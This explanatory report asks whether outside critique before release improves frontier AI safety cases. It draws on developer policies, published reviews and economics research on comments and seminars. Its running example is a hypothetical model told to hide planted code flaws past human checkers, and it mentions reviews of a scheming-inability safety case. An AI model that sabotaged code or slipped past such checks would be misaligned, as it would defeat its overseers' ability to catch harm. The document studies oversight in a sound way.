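# Does external critique before release improve frontier AI safety cases? Evidence from peer comments in economics and from reviews of AI developers

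## Safety cases, external review and three meanings of improvement

A safety case is a document that argues, step by step and from evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation, rail and offshore oil have written safety cases for decades, and some developers of the most capable AI models have started to write them in the last two years. These developers use safety cases to explain why they consider a release acceptable, and people outside the company sometimes read and criticise them.

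*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four components of a safety case. The objective defines "safe enough", if possible as a number. In the paper's own sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope sets out who can use the model and with which safeguards. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective, and the evidence supports the claims at the bottom. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Test results alone are therefore not a safety case, because they don't explain why the risk is acceptable.

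### The parts of a safety case in a small example

A hypothetical company wants its new model to write code for the company's own systems. The main claim in its safety case is that the model cannot get a deliberately planted flaw past the engineers who check its work. The evidence is a trial in which testers told the model to hide flaws in 200 short programs, and the engineers caught all 200. The argument linking this evidence to the claim is that a model that fails every time it is told to hide flaws would also fail if it tried without being told.

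A defeater is a specific doubt which, if it holds, weakens or overturns a step in the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three types:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. An engineer finds a planted flaw in the live system that the checkers passed last month.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The checkers knew about the trial and read more carefully than they do on an ordinary day.
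- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence and attacks the inference from it. Real changes to the company's code run to thousands of lines, so a perfect score on short programs proves little about them.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends including defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, in the safety case, because stating them explicitly shows where the case could fail and where it needs another safeguard.

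The developer then has to respond, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists five ways to do so. In the example, the company can rebut the doubt by showing that the checkers did not know about the trial. It can change the system or the argument, for instance by splitting every long change into short pieces before anyone checks it. It can add what Hawkins calls a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust a piece of evidence, for instance by describing how the testers ran the trial. It can add an operational argument, showing that the checkers go on reading every line once the model is in daily use. Or it can set up monitoring, such as a regular search of the live code for flaws that got through. Both a rebuttal and a confidence argument add text to the document without changing the system, whereas splitting the changes or searching the live code alters what the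 company does. Either kind of response can be a proper answer to a critic, but their effects on safety are very different.

### Why developers write them, and the problem of bias

Safety cases spread after a series of industrial disasters. Hawkins cites the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Companies in these industries had mostly shown safety by following design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, critics objected that following rules did not push a company to think through the safety of its whole system, and safety cases made the company explain why its system was safe.

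The same reasoning is attractive in AI, where the technology changes faster than anyone can write rules for it. In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) adopted safety cases for models that reach a "critical capability level", at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Anthropic's policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) once a model crossed a set threshold of skill at AI research. According to Anthropic, it became harder with each new model to be confident that the threshold had not been crossed, so the company decided to write reports on the risk of sabotage anyway. It published one for its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Later that month it made broader "risk reports" a standing requirement. These are published assessments of catastrophic risk from its models and work much like safety cases.

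In each of these arrangements, the developer writes the case for its own product. Hawkins defines confirmation bias as seeking evidence for a conclusion already reached while tending to ignore evidence against it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a manifesto for a stricter style of safety case, considers this bias a natural hazard of safety cases because their writers have to build a case in the system's favour. Financial incentives add to the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers compete on capability and speed while also judging whether their own models are too risky to release, and that safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but adds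 that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

An outside critic can start from the opposite conclusion, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) did in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* when they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This is a sensible corrective, but a team looking for danger can be just as selective as one looking for reassurance, so its objections need checking too. Hawkins worries that when a company leaves the search for weaknesses to a reviewer at the end, its own engineers have less reason to look for them along the way.

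### Four kinds of outside scrutiny

People outside a company can examine its safety work in several ways, and discussions of "third-party review" often don't distinguish between them. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, 2026, provides for four of them.

| Kind of scrutiny | What the outsider does | Provision in Anthropic's policy | What it might find in the coding example |
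|---|---|---|---|
| Private comment | Reads a draft and tells the developer what is wrong with it | Anthropic will "usually" seek feedback from trusted outside experts | The test programs are far shorter than real ones |
| Published review | Reads a full or nearly full version and publishes a critique | Reviewers comment publicly on the reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions | The same weakness, plus details of the trial that the company withheld without good reason |
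| Model evaluation | Tests the model itself | Risk reports include outside parties' test results "as appropriate" | A planted flaw that gets past the checkers |
| Compliance audit | Checks whether the developer followed its own rules | A third party checks procedure, and not substance, about once a year | The company skipped a trial it had promised to run |

External review is written critique of a developer's safety case, or of the methods behind it, by people outside the company. It consists of private comments and published reviews. Model evaluation and compliance audits serve different purposes. A tester can find a dangerous ability in a model without reading the developer's argument, and an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedure even if the resulting document is badly reasoned.

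Evidence that one kind works does not show that the others do. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This is a good reason to let outsiders test models, but it is little evidence about whether criticising an argument helps. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, they found that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, and they found only a few early examples of outsiders reviewing a company's own risk assessment. They also use "audit" more broadly, for any rigorous outside check of a developer's claims and practices that draws on non-public information.

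### Three things that can improve

Suppose a reviewer of the coding example objects that catching 200 flaws out of 200 does not establish that the model *cannot* get one through. If the checkers missed 1.5% of planted flaws, they would still catch all 200 about one time in twenty (0.985 to the power of 200 is roughly 0.05). At the 95% confidence level, the trial therefore rules out only miss rates above about 1.5%. A model that planted a flaw in each of 10,000 changes could still get 150 of them through. In response, the company replaces "cannot" with "succeeds in at most 1.5% of attempts" and shows the calculation.

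A safety case can improve by becoming better argued. Researchers can check for this by comparing the draft with the final text, or one edition with the next, and looking for clearer claims, defined terms and answers to defeaters. Readers who do not know which version came first could score both. Drafts are hard to obtain, however, because the public normally sees only the final version.

A more carefully worded conclusion is not necessarily more accurate. If the checkers miss 1% of flaws in daily use, the new wording is true and the old wording was false. If they miss 20%, because real changes are so much longer than the test programs, the new wording is more careful but still wrong. Only evidence from outside the document can show whether the conclusion is accurate, such as later tests, incidents, or monitoring records that confirm or contradict the predicted rate. For catastrophic risks,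 such evidence is scarce. A year without a disaster is likely whether a model is safe or has a one in a hundred chance of causing one. A reviewer's agreement with the conclusion is even weaker evidence, because the reviewer may share the developer's mistake.

Improvement can also mean a change in the company's decision. After reading the corrected figure, the company may still give the model the same work on the planned day, or it may add a second checker, keep the model away from the most sensitive code or wait for a trial on longer programs. To observe such a change, one needs to know what the company intended before the critique and what it did afterwards. Ideally one would also know its stated reason, because a delay might have another cause. Companies seldom publish their earlier intentions. Sometimes it is unclear whether the safety case was used in the decision at all. Barrett and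 colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case they reviewed in deciding to deploy its model or had written it only as research.

A document can therefore improve a good deal while the decision stays the same. This need not mean that the critique failed. If the risk was far below the company's limit, releasing the model was the right decision both before and after the correction. It is worrying, however, when better prose makes a wrong conclusion more persuasive to the executives who act on it.

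Research on safety cases in older industries does not fill the gap. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little work that tests whether safety cases make systems safer, and much of what exists consists of interviews and accounts of single projects. They ask for theories of *how* a safety case changes what people do, which could then be tested. Research on critique of safety cases needs such theories too. A list of corrected passages is a start, but someone still has to check whether those corrections changed a safeguard or a release.

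### Why timing matters

Before releasing a model, a developer can respond to a critic's objection by delaying the release, restricting who gets access or strengthening a safeguard. After release it has fewer options, such as correcting the record, improving the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, or writing a better document next time. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copies remain in circulation whatever a reviewer finds.

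Even a critique that arrives before release may be late by engineering standards. Hawkins calls it "after-the-fact assurance" when developers start the safety case after development is complete, too late for it to influence the design. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases in general for this. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and that tests on the finished engine are only one part of the argument. Most work on AI safety cases concentrates on the finished model. On this view, a reviewer who reads the case a month before launch can affect how the company releases the model but has very little influence on how the model is built.

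Whether outside criticism can change a developer's decision depends partly on when it arrives. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached a critical capability level goes to outside users only after an internal body has reviewed material including a safety case and accepted the remaining risk. Criticism could affect the decision at that point, but Google commits to involving outsiders only "where required or appropriate". Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each model, so many of the models it covers are already in public use. Private comments on a draft, if they arrive in time, go to the chief executive before approval. The approved report then goes to the company's board, and public reviewers receive it within a week of that submission and have 30 days to respond. Private comments therefore have a better chance of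 changing the decision than public reviews do, though Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the public review before the board's own.

Thorough review also takes time. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on one round of review, spread over three months, and they expect that developers under commercial pressure would want something faster. Doing the same work in Anthropic's 30 days would take about four people working full time.

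Outside critique before release could make a safety case better argued, make its conclusion more accurate or lead to a better release decision. Economics offers a comparison, because economists show drafts to colleagues and seminar audiences and revise them before submitting them to a journal, whose editor accepts or rejects them. Similarly, an AI developer can show a draft safety case to outside experts and revise it before executives decide whether to release the model. The two processes differ most in the final decision. The editor does not work for the author and judges the paper itself, whereas the executives run the company that wrote the safety case and are deciding about a model. Journal acceptance is therefore mainly evidence of a paper's quality, and less direct evidence that its conclusion is true or that acting on it would be wise.

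## Comments on drafts and the later success of economics papers

Economists usually use a note on a paper's first page to thank the people who commented on it, and many also list where they presented it. A researcher can count the commenters and presentations and check whether papers with longer lists end up in better journals. The economist Asier Minondo did this in *Comments are welcome* (2022) for papers whose authors had started them as PhD students. His main result is that a paper with seven more commenters and five more seminars than average appears in a journal of 43% higher quality. This is a correlation, and in much of the study he tries to rule out explanations other than helpful comments.

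### The sample and the counting rules

Minondo followed PhD candidates from the top 40 US economics departments who looked for their first jobs between 2000 and 2018. Each candidate picks a job market paper, which potential employers read and discuss in interviews. He used department web pages, some of which survive only in the Internet Archive, to identify each candidate's job market paper and the other projects they could have picked. He left out most projects with a co-author who already held a PhD. He then checked which projects had appeared in a ranked journal by July 2020.

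| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| PhD candidates | 2,113 |
| Projects they could have used as job market papers | 5,175 |
| Projects that appeared in a ranked journal | 858 |
| Published papers whose seminars and conferences he could count | 719 |
| Papers he could compare with another by the same author | 302 |

The sample shrank from 858 to 719 papers because the rest thanked "numerous seminar participants" or the like without naming the seminars. The sample is also uneven because old web pages survive for only some departments. More than a third of the published papers came from MIT and Berkeley.

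Minondo measured individual comments on each paper by counting the scholars named in the acknowledgements of the published version. He included the candidate's mentors but left out journal editors and anyone thanked only for research assistance or data. He measured collective comments by separately counting the seminars and the conferences at which the author had presented the paper. In his own article, Minondo names eight scholars, one university seminar, one workshop and one congress, which would count as eight individual comments, one seminar and two conferences. He also thanks two anonymous referees, who presumably would not count because they are unnamed.

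The average paper had ten commenters, three seminars and one conference. But the median paper had one seminar, 280 of the 719 had none, and one had 27.

These are counts of people and events, so a colleague who found a fatal error counts the same as one who suggested a reference or one whose advice the author ignored. The acknowledgements also don't show when the advice arrived. *Comments are welcome* thanked one named colleague in an early draft (Minondo, 2019), three in the working-paper version (Minondo, 2020) and eight in the published article. A published list therefore covers the whole period before publication, possibly including advice that came after a journal had first seen the paper. Nobody can separate the comments that came before submission from the rest, which is a real drawback for studying critique before release.

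### Why good papers might collect more comments anyway

In the 2019 draft, Minondo sets out a simple model of where a paper's quality comes from:

quality = idea^a × author^b × comments^c × seminars^d

The ingredients multiply because a good idea gives a skilled author more to work with and lets colleagues give more useful advice. Each exponent measures how strongly its ingredient matters. If better ideas also attract more comments, and a researcher has no measure of the idea's quality, the estimate of c will be too high because it will include part of the idea's effect. The same happens if better authors attract more comments and the researcher has no measure of the author's skill.

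There are good reasons to expect both problems. *Who presents and where?* (Minondo, 2020) examined 1,553 seminars that US economics departments held in 2018 and found that departments were more likely to invite stronger scholars. That study covers professors rather than students, but strong students also meet more people who might read their work. As for ideas, an author with three projects and one seminar slot will normally present the most promising project.

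One way to measure the quality of a project's idea is to see whether the author chose it as their job market paper. *A Guide and Advice for Economists* (Cawley, 2016) tells candidates that employers will judge them "overwhelmingly" by this paper and how they present it, so candidates have a strong reason to choose their best project. The choice therefore signals how good the author thought the project was while all their projects were still in progress.

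Minondo first measures author quality by the rank of the institution that hired the candidate. He admits that this measure is noisy, because people also choose jobs for family reasons. Also, if comments improve a job market paper and the better paper wins its author a better job, then controlling for the job hides part of the comments' effect. His stricter method, author fixed effects, compares papers by the same person, so it doesn't need the job as a measure of quality.

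### The regression

The main equation in the 2022 article is:

ln Q = β₁ ln(I + 1) + β₂ ln(S + 1) + β₃ ln(C + 1) + β₄ ln A + β₅ M + γ + λ + ε

Q is the score of the journal in the year it published the paper. I is the number of individual commenters, S the number of seminars and C the number of conferences. A is the quality of the author's first job, and M equals 1 for a job market paper and 0 for any other. γ allows for differences between PhD departments, some of which have closer ties to journal editors, and λ allows for differences between graduating years, since recent graduates have had less time to publish. ε is everything else that affects Q. The logarithm of journal quality is therefore a weighted sum of the logarithms of the feedback counts, with weights β to be estimated, plus allowances for the author, the idea, the department and the year.

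Adding 1 to each count keeps papers with no feedback in the sample, because zero has no logarithm. The logarithms also make each extra comment or seminar count for less than the one before. At the final estimated seminar weight of 0.271, a paper's first seminar is associated with a 21% better journal, and its fourth with a further 6% improvement.

Author fixed effects replace A, γ and λ with one term for each author. For someone with two published papers, this amounts to subtracting one paper's equation from the other's. Anything the two papers share cancels out, including the author's talent, the department's prestige and a habit of thanking many people. The regression then tests whether the paper with more comments and seminars reached the better journal, after allowing for which one was the job market paper. The sample is much smaller because authors with only one published paper drop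 out.

| What the estimate holds constant | Individual comments | Seminars | Conferences | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department and year, with each kind of feedback on its own | 0.535 | 0.426 | 0.392 | 858 for comments, 719 for the others |
| Department and year, with all three kinds together | 0.363 | 0.292 | −0.035 | 719 |
| The same, plus the author's first job | 0.347 | 0.270 | −0.032 | 719 |
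| The same, plus job market status | 0.318 | 0.144 | 0.003 | 719 |
| Author fixed effects and job market status | 0.310 | 0.271 | −0.091 | 302 |

The weight on seminars falls by almost half once job market status is added to the equation, as one would expect if authors save their seminar invitations for their best work. It rises back to 0.271 with author fixed effects, which is odd because a stricter control would normally shrink an inflated estimate further. The most likely reason is that this estimate uses a smaller and different set of papers. The standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the estimate, more than doubles from 0.045 to 0.102. A cautious reader could reasonably prefer the larger sample, where the calculation behind the headline 43% gives 31%.

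### Reworking the 43%

The calculation starts from a paper with ten commenters and three seminars, the averages. It then adds one standard deviation (a measure of how much papers typically differ) to each, giving 17 commenters and eight seminars.

- Comments: (ln 17 − ln 10) × 0.310 ≈ 0.16
- Seminars: (ln 8 − ln 3) × 0.271 ≈ 0.27
- Together: about 0.43

Minondo reads 0.43 as 43%, but it is a difference between logarithms, which is close to the percentage change only when the change is small. Converting it gives e^0.43 ≈ 1.54, an increase of 54%. He makes this conversion elsewhere in the article, where he turns a coefficient of 0.530 on job market status into a 70% better journal.

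The calculation also leaves out the 1 that the equation adds to each count. Including it means comparing ln 18 with ln 11 for comments and ln 9 with ln 4 for seminars, which gives a total of 0.37, or 45% after conversion. The two shortcuts nearly cancel, so 43% is close to what the equation implies.

Minondo compares this to a move from the *Review of Economics and Statistics* to the *American Economic Review*, one of the five most prestigious journals in the field. That is a big step for a young economist, but it is only about two fifths of a standard deviation in log quality across the journals in the sample. The estimate is also imprecise. Based on the standard errors, the part due to comments could plausibly be anything from 5% to 32%, and the part due to seminars from 7% to 59%.

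Earlier versions reported different headline figures. The 2020 working paper reported 47%, from 685 papers, 276 of which were used in the within-author comparison. The 2019 draft reported 53%, or 44% when Minondo gave more weight to feedback from better institutions. The 53% is higher than the later figures only because the 2019 draft multiplied the weights by the percentage increases in comments and seminars, which overstates the result when the increases are large. With the later method, the 53% becomes 36%, so the three versions give 36%, 47% and 43%, from earliest to latest. All three estimates are positive, but the differences between them show how much a few dozen extra papers can change the result.

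### Who gave the comments, and where

The 2022 article also separates feedback by its source. Both columns below allow for job market status.

| Source of feedback | Without author fixed effects | With author fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Comments from top-10 scholars | 0.405 | 0.255 |
| Comments from other scholars | 0.059 | 0.189 |
| Seminars at top-10 institutions | 0.176 | 0.274 |
| Seminars elsewhere | −0.131 | −0.022 |
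| Leading conferences | 0.401 | 0.068 |
| Other conferences | −0.050 | −0.112 |

"Top-10 scholars" refers to the top tenth of the 57,406 registered authors in RePEc, a large bibliographic database, or about 5,700 economists (*Top 10% Authors, as of November 2019*, 2019). If "top-10 institutions" also means the top tenth, there are nearly a thousand of them, since the institutional ranking lists 494 in its top 5%.

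Minondo concludes that comments from top scholars are more strongly associated with journal quality. The gap is wide in the left-hand column but narrower among papers by the same author, where the estimates are 0.255 and 0.189. Each has a standard error of about 0.125, so chance could easily account for the difference. In the 2020 working paper, Minondo called a similar gap "not large".

The contrast between seminars is sharper, with a clear association at top institutions and no clear one elsewhere. Even here, the estimate for other seminars is so imprecise that the true figure could be as high as the one for top institutions. A top department may give better advice, or may just be better at picking good papers to hear. A developer choosing reviewers for a safety case therefore can't take these results as proof that prestigious reviewers find more problems.

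Presenting at conferences is associated with a paper's later success when the regression includes no other form of feedback. The association disappears once comments and seminars are included, because papers presented at conferences also tend to have more seminars and commenters. Minondo adds that even leading conferences, such as the American Economic Association's annual meeting, make no difference, but the estimates are too imprecise to show this. The coefficient on leading conferences is positive and sizeable until author fixed effects are added, and the estimate then has a standard error of 0.360, so it can't rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

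In a comparison that appears only in the working paper, Minondo classified papers as theoretical or empirical by counting words such as "theorem" and "regression", and found similar associations for both. This is mildly encouraging for safety cases, which contain both reasoning and test results.

### How comments could improve a paper

Minondo lists six ways in which colleagues can help:

- They inspire new research ideas.
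- They point out data, methods and literature that the author did not know about.
- They find flaws and limitations.
- They help the author explain what the paper adds to earlier work.
- They give critical advice on particular parts.
- They suggest further analyses and directions for later research.

The list is plausible, but the data cannot show which of these matter, because acknowledgements name people without recording what they said. This is important because finding a flaw or asking for another analysis can change a paper's conclusion, while explaining the contribution better can get the paper into a better journal without changing any of its results.

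Cawley advises candidates to ask for critiques from people who have never seen the work, because authors have blind spots. He also tells them to write down comments during a talk, partly to guide revisions and partly because a speaker can then note a complaint, thank the person and move on, which means an author can record an objection and still do nothing about it.

### Journal rank and unpublished papers

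Each journal's score is its Scimago Journal Ranking, which is based on how often other journals cite its recent articles and gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals. Minondo chose it over citations to the papers because the papers differ widely in age, and older ones have had longer to collect citations. That is a fair reason, but the score is the same for every paper in a journal, regardless of quality, and doesn't show whether a paper's findings are correct.

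Seminars might also help a paper by making it known. An editor who has heard a talk may look more kindly on the paper later, even if the audience's comments did not improve it. Minondo replies that the median paper had only one seminar, so authors could hardly have chosen their audiences for this purpose. This reply is weaker for the headline figure, which compares three seminars with eight, because an author who gives eight talks at good departments will probably meet several future referees without planning to.

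Only 17% of the projects had appeared in a ranked journal, and the results apply only to those, as Minondo acknowledges. He did not study the chance of publication because many candidates take jobs where research is not a priority and never try to publish, so an unpublished paper is not necessarily a poor one. This is sensible, but it leaves out what may be the most valuable effect of criticism. If a colleague finds a fatal error and the author abandons the paper, the comment has worked, but the paper never enters the sample. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a critique that stops a release.

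### Acknowledgements as flattery

An author may thank a famous economist who contributed almost nothing, hoping to impress an editor or please someone who could help the author's career. Minondo responds that his candidates all come from top departments, where famous names are so common in acknowledgements that one more would not stand out. He adds that earlier studies still found a link between acknowledgements and a paper's success after controlling for such behaviour. Author fixed effects also account for any habit of thanking too many people.

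He also argues that if flattery were the only motive, longer lists would not be associated with better journals. This last argument is weak, because flattery would produce that pattern if it works on editors. Author fixed effects are the best answer, but they only remove habits that are the same across all of an author's papers. They do not help if someone pads the list only on a paper going to a top journal.

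### Effort and time

Authors who spend longer on a paper have more chances to collect comments, and the extra work, rather than the comments, may explain why the paper does well. Minondo tests this by controlling for the number of years between the candidate's entry into the job market and the paper's publication. The weights on comments and seminars change little. With author fixed effects, the weight on comments falls from 0.310 to 0.288 and the weight on seminars from 0.271 to 0.262.

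When he compared papers by the same author, the weight on time itself barely changed, from 0.041 to 0.039. He reports that it became zero, but it only lost its statistical significance because the smaller sample made it less precise. Years are also a rough measure of effort. As he points out, a paper can take a long time because several journals rejected it, because a good journal asked for more rounds of revision or because the author was busy with other projects. The test makes it unlikely that the passing of time explains the result, but it can't rule out that authors worked harder, in the same number of years, on the papers they showed to more people.

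### Promising papers attract more comments

Minondo uses job market status to address the most serious objection, that papers get more comments because they are promising. Job market papers did receive more feedback, with a median of 12 commenters and four seminars, compared with seven commenters and one seminar for other papers. But job market status only shows which paper was the candidate's best, not how much better it was than their other papers.

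Suppose one candidate has two papers of nearly equal quality, and another has a brilliant job market paper and an ordinary second one. The equation makes the same adjustment for both candidates. If the brilliant paper gets a dozen seminar invitations and is then published in a top journal, the equation attributes to the seminars quality that the paper already had. Author fixed effects don't solve this, because the difference is between two papers by the same person.

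Hiring makes the problem worse. According to Cawley, candidates in a survey covering 2007 to 2010 averaged 5.7 campus visits, and a visit normally includes a 90-minute seminar on the job market paper. Employers offer these visits after interviewing the candidate, and often they already have the paper. If authors list such talks in their acknowledgements, the number of seminars partly measures how many employers already liked the paper. Minondo excluded recruitment seminars from his study of who gets invited to present, but he describes no such exclusion in *Comments are welcome*.

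In the 2020 working paper, Minondo argued that once the author and the job market status are known, the remaining differences in feedback are "mostly random". He leaned towards a causal interpretation on that basis, though he acknowledged that he had no natural experiment, meaning an outside event that gave some papers more comments by chance. He dropped this argument from the 2022 article, where the abstract replaces "increases" with "is associated with" and the conclusion describes the evidence for an effect as "suggestive". He does not explain the change, so we can't tell whether one of his own commenters or referees asked for it. The new wording fits the evidence better, because showing that comments cause the improvement would require papers that got more or less feedback for reasons unrelated to how good they already looked.

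## Tests of whether comments cause the improvement in economics

Feedback can help a paper in two ways. The author may change the paper in response, by repairing a flaw or adding an analysis. The paper may also become better known, because anyone who reads a draft or hears it at a seminar might later cite it, referee it or edit the journal that receives it. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2020) call the first effect "maturation" and the second "advertisement". Most researchers in this area measure success by citations or journal rank, which either effect can raise.

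The difference matters for safety cases because a developer's executives will receive the document whether or not outsiders have heard of it. The economics evidence is therefore relevant only as far as it concerns maturation.

### Counting commenters in economics, accounting and finance

David Laband and Robert Tollison published an early study of acknowledgements in 2000. They wanted to know what informal comments are worth to an author and how far they can replace a coauthor, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Didn’t Bob Tollison write a paper on this once?* (2008). They counted the commenters thanked in 251 articles from the *Review of Economics and Statistics* of 1976 to 1980, and the citations each article received over the next six years. Articles with more commenters received more citations, even after Laband and Tollison allowed for the article's length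 and its authors' earlier citations. But once they also allowed for how often the commenters were cited, the number of commenters was no longer clearly associated with an article's citations. Eminent commenters may give better advice, or they may mostly read drafts by people who are already well placed.

*The importance of circulating and presenting manuscripts* (Brown, 2005) examined seminars and conferences as well as comments, using 256 papers that three leading accounting journals published between 2000 and 2002. Papers with more seminars had more citations, while commenters and conferences made no clear difference. Brown controlled for whether a paper had many downloads from SSRN, an online archive of working papers, which removes some of the effect of publicity. As editor of *The Accounting Review*, he could also examine its acceptance decisions, and seminars predicted acceptance. This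 part of the study is valuable because it includes rejected papers, which studies of published articles leave out.

The largest of these studies, Rose and Georg's *What 5,000 Acknowledgements Tell Us About Informal Collaboration in Financial Economics* (2021), covers 5,769 papers from six finance journals between 1997 and 2011. Papers in the three top journals thanked 10.7 commenters on average, compared with 6.2 in the other three. Rose and Georg estimated that each additional commenter was associated with about 1.3% more citations, and each additional seminar with about 1% more, after controlling for journal, year, paper length, number of authors, and the authors' and commenters' citation records.

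| Study | Papers | Commenters | Seminars | Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laband and Tollison | 251 in economics | More citations | Not counted | Not counted |
| Brown | 256 in accounting | No clear association | More citations | No clear association |
| Rose and Georg | 5,769 in finance | More citations | More citations | More citations after five years, but not after ten |

The studies agree that papers with more seminars do better and that conferences matter little after controlling for the other kinds of feedback. Minondo found the same. They disagree about individual commenters, perhaps only because their samples differ in size. When Rose and Georg ran nearly the same regression as Brown on their own sample, each commenter was associated with about 2% more citations. Their sample had more than twenty times as many papers, so they could detect associations too weak to detect in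 Brown's.

Seminars were much more closely linked to publication in a top journal than to later citations. In the equation for whether a paper reached a top journal, the weight on a seminar was five times the weight on a commenter. In the equations for citations, which compare papers within the same journal, the two weights were about equal. Any effect of seminars therefore seems to occur mostly by the time a journal accepts the paper. This pattern would be consistent with seminars improving papers, editors having already heard the talk, or departments inviting authors whose work looks promising.

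Rose and Georg explicitly make no causal claim. Unlike Minondo, they had no measure of how good the original idea was and did not compare papers by the same author.

Rose and Georg looked closely at whether authors use acknowledgements strategically. Some authors are suspected of thanking a harsh critic who has never seen the paper, so that the editor will choose a different referee. Rose and Georg doubt that this is common. Half of the papers thank someone whom no other paper in the data thanks, and most authors list their commenters alphabetically, which doesn't make famous names stand out. Alphabetical order doesn't prove that everyone on the list helped, though.

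Some of what looks like advice on a draft may have arrived after the author submitted the paper. Rose and Georg left out the editors of the journal that published each paper, but many of the people thanked most often were still editors, presumably of other journals. Rose and Georg suggest that some authors may be thanking editors who rejected the paper.

### The deaths of helpful immunologists

To separate the effect of feedback from the promise of the paper, a researcher needs an event that authors did not choose and that changes how much help they get. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, used the deaths of scientists as such events. He studied immunology rather than economics because immunologists often collaborate and also thank people who helped them.

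Oettl identified 360 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008. He dropped those with common surnames, whom he might have confused with others, and those whose careers had lasted more than 50 years. He then matched 149 of the rest to living immunologists with similar records. For each scientist, he measured the yearly output of their coauthors, about 64 on average, giving more weight to articles in more-cited journals. He left out anything the coauthors had written with the scientist who died, so that the measure wouldn't fall just because joint papers stopped.

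He called scientists helpful if they had been in the top fifth for acknowledgements in the *Journal of Immunology* in any year. In 1995 this took three acknowledgements. He called them productive if they had reached the top 5% for both citations and journal-weighted output.

| Scientist who died | Number | Change in coauthors' output, relative to the death of a scientist who was neither |
|---|---|---|
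| Productive and helpful | 35 | −16% |
| Helpful only | 28 | −14% |
| Productive only | 17 | +8%, which chance could explain |

The coauthors of helpful scientists kept publishing about as many articles as the comparison group, but in lower-ranked journals. Their later work received 22% to 27% fewer citations.

The last row of the table weakens the rival explanation that the benefit comes from a scientist's contacts and prestige. Prominent scientists who rarely helped anyone would also have had these to share, yet losing one did no visible harm, though there were only 17 such scientists. Favours from editors are not a good explanation either, at least at the field's main journal, because none of the 28 scientists in the "helpful only" group had ever edited it.

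Oettl also sorted acknowledgements by keyword to see which kind of help mattered. Coauthors' output fell by 15% after the death of someone thanked for ideas, advice or criticism, and by 10% after the death of someone thanked for materials such as cells and antibodies. For technical assistance the fall was 4%, too small to distinguish from zero. Oettl concludes that conceptual help matters most. This is plausible, but the gap between advice and materials is only about as large as the standard error of either estimate.

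Besides commenting on drafts, a generous colleague may suggest new projects, introduce people to each other and write references, and all of that ends with the death too. Oettl counted thanks from the whole field, so he did not know whether the scientist had ever commented on the coauthor's own papers. He measured where the coauthors' later articles appeared and who cited them, but did not examine their content. His results are good evidence that helpful people make their colleagues more successful, but weaker evidence that comments on a draft improve it.

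### A hurricane and a cancelled conference

In August 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting less than 48 hours before the start. The organisers had already accepted the papers and printed the programme, so neither they nor the authors chose which papers would not be presented. De Leon and McQuillin used the cancellation to estimate how a conference affects a paper.

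They could not simply compare the 2012 papers with those of earlier years, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. They therefore used a second meeting, that of the Midwest Political Science Association, which took place every year as planned:

effect of cancellation = (2012 papers − earlier papers, cancelled series) − (2012 papers − earlier papers, Midwest series)

The second bracket estimates how much worse the 2012 papers would have looked anyway. The method works if the two series would otherwise have changed in parallel. The mix of authors at the two meetings changed similarly over the period, which supports this assumption.

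Within four years, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had at least one citation. De Leon and McQuillin estimate that the figure would have been 5.7 percentage points higher, an increase of 39%, if the meeting had gone ahead. The plausible range is wide, from almost nothing to about 11 points. The estimate rises to 9.1 points when they compare papers by the same author. It falls to 4.7 points and is no longer statistically significant when they use only closely matched papers and don't compare papers by the same author.

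They then tried to separate maturation from advertisement by looking at who cited the papers. If a conference mainly advertises papers, cancelling it should mostly reduce citations from people who would have attended.

| At least one citation from | Share of papers | Fall after the cancellation | Fall as a proportion of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone not at the conference | 17.6% | 7.6 points | 43% |
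| Someone at the conference | 11.7% | 5.3 points | 46% |
| Someone in the same session | 2.1% | 2.4 points | 116% |

The first two proportions are almost equal, which suggests that the conference did more than advertise papers to the people who came. The third is much larger and hints at some advertising within the session, where the presenters, chair and discussants, usually six or seven people, hear about each other's work in detail. (The fall can exceed the average because it is an estimate, and an imprecise one.)

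The share of papers that could be found in Google Scholar two years later was also 5 to 16 percentage points lower for the cancelled meeting, depending on the method. De Leon and McQuillin take this as a sign that some projects stalled. The benefits of attending were clearest for less experienced authors and seemed to come from maturation. For established authors, the clearest effect was citations from others in the session, which looks like advertisement.

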